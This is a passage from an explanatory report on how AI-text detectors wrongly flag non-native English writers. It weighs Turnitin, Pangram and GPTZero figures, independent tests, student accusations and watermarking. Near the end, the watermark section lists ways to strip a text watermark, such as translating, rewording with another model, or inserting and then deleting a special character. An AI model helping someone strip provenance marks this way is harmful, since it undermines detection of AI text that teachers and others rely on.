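Corrected errors probably explain only part of the rise in scores. Two-thirds of the edits mixed different kinds of change, and only 16% were purely grammatical. For the simplest probability-based detectors, the rise correlated more strongly with the total amount of editing (0.29) than with the share of grammar corrections (0.11). Corrected errors also do not explain why MAGE's rate fell. As a trained classifier, MAGE may have learned to associate polished prose with human authors, but RoBERTa is also a trained classifier, and its rate rose slightly. A direct test would correct only the errors in one copy of each document and enrich only the vocabulary in another.

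The study has no texts by native speakers, so it cannot show whether any of the detectors is biased against non-native writers. It also has no AI-written texts, so Binoculars' rate of 0% does not show that it is a good detector at this threshold.

One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, which sells the kind of editing they studied. Wordvice's editing made two of the detectors noticeably more likely to flag its customers' work, so the results do not favor the company.

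## Commercial detectors, accusations against students, and watermarks

Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities use, added an AI detector in April 2023. Liang and colleagues had tested seven detectors the month before, and Turnitin's was not among them. In its reply that autumn, Turnitin objected that the finding was based on only 91 TOEFL essays, all of which, it said, had fewer than 150 words. Turnitin's detector does not score texts that short. The company had raised its minimum to 300 words after checking 800,000 academic texts from before ChatGPT and finding too many false positives among the short ones.

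The objection about length is partly right. Detectors have less evidence in a short text, so they make more errors whoever the writer is, and the 61% rate on very short essays may not hold for term papers. But length alone could explain the gap between the two groups only if the American essays were longer, and Turnitin's reply does not compare their lengths.

### Turnitin's own test

Turnitin then ran its detector on human-written English from three collections of student and learner writing (ASAP, PELIC and ICNALE). For both native and non-native writers, it sampled up to 2,000 texts of 150 to 300 words and up to 2,000 texts of 300 words or more. It found no statistically significant difference between native and non-native writers for the longer texts. *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* (Emi, 2025), an article from the rival company Pangram, reports the false positive rates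 for these texts as 1.4% for non-native writers and 1.3% for native writers.

If each group had the full 2,000 texts, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so the test rules out a gap of more than about one point for writing of this kind. This is much stronger evidence than "not significant" alone suggests.

In texts under 300 words, the gap between the groups was larger, and the false positive rate was significantly above Turnitin's target of 1%. Turnitin's own data therefore point to the same problem in short texts that the Stanford researchers reported. Its customers avoid this problem only because the detector does not score texts that short.

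The main weakness is the choice of texts. Most of the non-native writing came from short persuasive or informative tasks like those set in secondary schools, but much of what Turnitin's customers submit is university work. Turnitin says it could find no comparable public collection of full-length university work by both groups. Outsiders have also had little chance to test the detector. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin declined to let journalists test it and that the company puts its error rate for individual sentences at 4%.

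### What Pangram and GPTZero report

Pangram and GPTZero have since repeated Turnitin's test on texts of at least 300 words from the same three collections:

| Detector | Year | False positives, non-native writers | False positives, native writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | 2023 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Pangram | 2025 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| GPTZero 5.0 | 2026 | 0 of 5,527 texts | 0 of 4,097 texts |

Both companies use these figures to advertise their lead over Turnitin. The figures compare their recent products with a Turnitin model from 2023, so they cannot show how the three compare today.

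Pangram's larger test covered 25,021 texts by non-native writers, including the 91 TOEFL essays, and wrongly flagged eight, a false positive rate of 0.032%. Emi writes that this is not significantly higher than Pangram's general rate of 0.01%, but that looks wrong. At 0.01%, a sample of this size would produce two or three false positives on average, and eight or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Pangram may well have been about three times as likely to flag these writers as people in general, though the difference is only about two texts in 10,000.

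GPTZero reports no false positives on 13,461 texts by non-native writers from five learner collections, again with a minimum of 300 words. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.02%, while the same result on the 91 TOEFL essays is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%.

GPTZero also flagged none of 10,402 essays by American students, 914 of them by English-language learners. The company describes these essays as a held-out portion of a larger collection, PERSUADE 2.0, which suggests that it trained the detector on other essays from that collection. If so, the detector had been trained on similar students' answers to similar questions, the same advantage that ETS's purpose-built detectors had with GRE essays. The company does not say in its article whether it kept the five learner collections out of training.

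The two companies explain their low rates differently. Pangram trains on informal and multilingual writing, searches for human texts that its model mistakes for AI, and adds them to the training data. It also asks AI models to write in the style of a non-native speaker, so that simple English appears in both the human and AI training texts and stops being a sign of AI. GPTZero trained a separate model to identify texts likely to be by non-native writers before the detector classifies them. That could protect learners, but it might also make the detector more likely to miss AI text that imitates a learner. Neither company's figures for learner writing include the share of such AI text that its detector catches.

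### Independent tests

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors with one open-source detector on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. Four AI models wrote matching passages. With every threshold at 0.5, the results were:

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
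| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The table shows a large gap between commercial and open-source detectors, but its only open-source detector is an old classifier trained on GPT-2's output. Even with thresholds tuned to each genre, it flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages. Several open detectors in Stowe and colleagues' study performed much better, so a school should not conclude from this table that only paid products work.

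Jabarian and Imas did not compare native and non-native writers. Of their 1,992 passages, 1,000 came from novels and the rest from news articles, blogs, product and restaurant reviews, and résumés. None were student essays. A detector that classifies Victorian fiction perfectly could still wrongly flag an essay by a non-native student.

Later tests also find low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero. In June 2026 Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 passages by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.00% for Pangram 4.1, which caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents.

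Web pages provide a larger sample. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 pages from a control period. An open detector had flagged 1,593 pages that Pangram judged free of AI writing. This is indirect evidence about non-native writers, because a web sample this large very probably contains a lot of their English. If they had written only 1,000 of the pages, a 5% false positive rate for them would have produced about 50 flags. However, people who publish web pages may write better English than language students, and the researchers did not record anyone's first language.

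*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) includes a test of GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays written before ChatGPT. Both detectors had very low false positive rates when the researchers counted only the label "AI". The rates were much higher when they also counted "mixed", the label for text that is part human and part AI. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" labels and accepting low-confidence verdicts raised the rate about tenfold. An admissions office that treats every label other than "human" as grounds for an accusation could therefore falsely accuse many more applicants.

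None of these tests separates writers by first language. Park and colleagues did examine non-native writing, but they tested no commercial product. The only independent result for a commercial detector on the TOEFL essays comes from Al Ali and colleagues, who found that Plagramme flagged 23% of them. The direct evidence on how Pangram and GPTZero perform with non-native writers still comes from the companies, although the independent tests make their low figures more believable. For Turnitin, even the company's own evidence is three years old.

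### Reported accusations

In the spring of 2023, Taylor Hahn, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins University, noticed that Turnitin was much more likely to flag work by his international students. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes two of his cases. Turnitin labelled more than 90% of one student's paper as AI-generated. When Hahn raised this with the student, the student immediately produced drafts and highlighted readings. In the other case, Turnitin flagged most of a paper that Hahn had helped the student outline and draft.

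These cases are good evidence that Turnitin made mistakes, because Hahn saw the work behind the papers, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it made them. The article gives no count of the papers Hahn marked or of how many Turnitin flagged in each group, and a few memorable cases can look like a pattern. The cases also don't contradict Turnitin's test, which contained little of the kind of writing Hahn was grading.

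Counts of accusations would also be an unreliable measure of a detector's bias. Emi points out that a teacher who suspects non-native students of cheating may check their work more often. Those students would then face more false accusations even if the detector had equal error rates for native and non-native writers.

An accusation can also have more serious consequences for international students. Universities routinely warn them that a misconduct charge can lead to suspension or expulsion, which would undermine their visa status. A Vietnamese student in Ohio told The Markup they feared for their merit scholarship and reputation. The article documents the warnings and the fear of deportation, but it does not describe anyone who lost a visa because of a detector.

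### How universities treat the scores

Some universities rejected detectors early. The University of Pittsburgh's teaching centre tested several and told staff in June 2023 that it did not support using any of them, citing lost trust and possible legal sanctions. Turnitin began letting institutions hide its AI score that month, but only 2% had done so by the end of July.

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. The university had submitted about 75,000 papers to Turnitin the previous year, so a false positive rate of 1% implied about 750 wrongly flagged papers, according to *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), a post for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank. The figure assumes that students wrote nearly all of the papers themselves, but even a low false positive rate would wrongly flag many papers at that scale.

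Do, who runs an education technology company, recommends that universities never treat a score as sufficient evidence of misconduct, that they publish the false positive rate they assume, and that they give weight to drafts, version histories and a student's ability to discuss the work. Do's advice does not show how many universities followed it in 2026. Do also says that error rates are highest for students who learned English later, which fits the 2023 results better than most results since.

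The companies give similar advice. Turnitin tells teachers to use a score to start a conversation with the student. That worked for Hahn's student because the student had drafts to show. A student who writes in one sitting and keeps no notes would have had a harder time.

### What a flag is worth

A teacher looking at a flagged essay needs to know the chance that AI wrote it. The false positive rate alone does not give that number, which also depends on how common AI-written essays are.

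Take an illustrative set of 1,000 essays submitted by non-native writers, of which 100 are AI-written, and suppose the detector catches 90 of those. The other 900 essays are human-written:

| False positive rate | Human essays flagged | AI essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 549 | 90 | 14% |
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 91% |

At the seven detectors' average false positive rate in 2023, about six of every seven flagged students would be innocent. At a 1% false positive rate, one in eleven would be innocent, which is still far too many for a university to punish students based on a flag alone.

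The last column also depends on the assumption that 10% of the essays are AI-written. If only 30 of the 1,000 essays were AI-written, a detector with the same catch rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 27 AI essays and about 10 human ones, so the share of flagged essays that are AI-written would fall to 74%. In a survey that Do cites, the share of UK undergraduates who put AI-generated text directly into their submissions rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. These figures are for students, not essays, so they only roughly indicate which assumption is closer to reality.

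Students also submit more than one essay. At a false positive rate of 1%, a student who hands in 20 essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's style once is likely to do it again. Fewer students would then be falsely accused, but some would be accused repeatedly, and repeated flags could easily look like confirmation.

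The example leaves out students who wrote an essay and then had AI improve the English, which has obvious appeal for people writing in a second language. Jabarian and Imas suggest that a strict limit on false positives would keep most such writers from being flagged. In a study by Karr and colleagues, however, Pangram flagged 80% of research abstracts from 2023 to 2025 after Gemini had refined them, and GPTZero flagged 49%. Pangram also flagged 15% of the originals and GPTZero 9%, so some may already have contained AI text, but far too few to account for the increase. For many non-native writers, being flagged for AI-polished English may now be a greater risk than a false positive on unaided work.

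### Watermarks as an alternative

Liang and colleagues suggested watermarks because detecting one does not require judging how predictable a person's prose is. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI reliability, describes a common method. Before the model picks each token, the software randomly assigns some of the vocabulary to a "green" list and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from it. A reader notices nothing, but a program that can reconstruct the lists can count the green tokens and test whether there are more than chance would produce.

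If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a person who doesn't know the lists will use about 100 green tokens in a 200-token text, give or take about 7. A watermarked text might have 140, which would happen by chance in far fewer than one in a million texts. Because the lists are random, simple words are no more likely to be green than rare ones, so a learner's limited vocabulary should not raise the count.

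This protection may not extend to every kind of watermark. Some newer systems use neural networks trained to insert and recognise the pattern. Yang and colleagues, including James Zou of the 2023 study, warn that such a system might misclassify non-native writers' essays more often if it were trained on native speakers' English. They cite no measurements.

A more immediate problem is that a watermark works only if the developer adds it, and anyone can run an open model without one. This is one reason Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* expects watermarks to be of limited use in high-stakes settings. OpenAI says in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that it has developed a highly accurate text watermark that survives local paraphrasing. But students can defeat the watermark by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or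 asking the original model to insert a special character between all the words and then deleting that character.

A missing watermark therefore does not prove whether a person or an AI wrote a text. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*, the company's image-checking tool likewise gives no definite conclusion when it finds no watermark or metadata. A student wrongly flagged by an ordinary detector could not use the absence of a watermark as a defence.

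In August 2024, OpenAI was still weighing whether to release its text watermark. One of its stated concerns was that, according to its research, the watermark could disproportionately affect some groups, for example by stigmatizing non-native speakers who rely on AI for help with their English. This differs from the problem in the 2023 study. The watermark would correctly show that AI had produced the wording, but a reader might wrongly conclude that AI had also supplied the ideas.

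The strength of the watermark left by polishing probably depends on how much the model rewrites. If it copies a student's sentence and corrects one verb, it has almost no opportunity to favor green tokens, and the watermark will be faint. If it rephrases whole paragraphs, the result could look much like an essay written entirely by AI. In *Silent Discrimination*, Xie proposes to study this using 1,500 TOEFL essays and three levels of AI assistance. The abstract refers to demonstrating a disproportionate effect on international students, but the University of Pennsylvania's Mack Institute lists the work as a funded research proposal, so the size of any such effect is still unknown.
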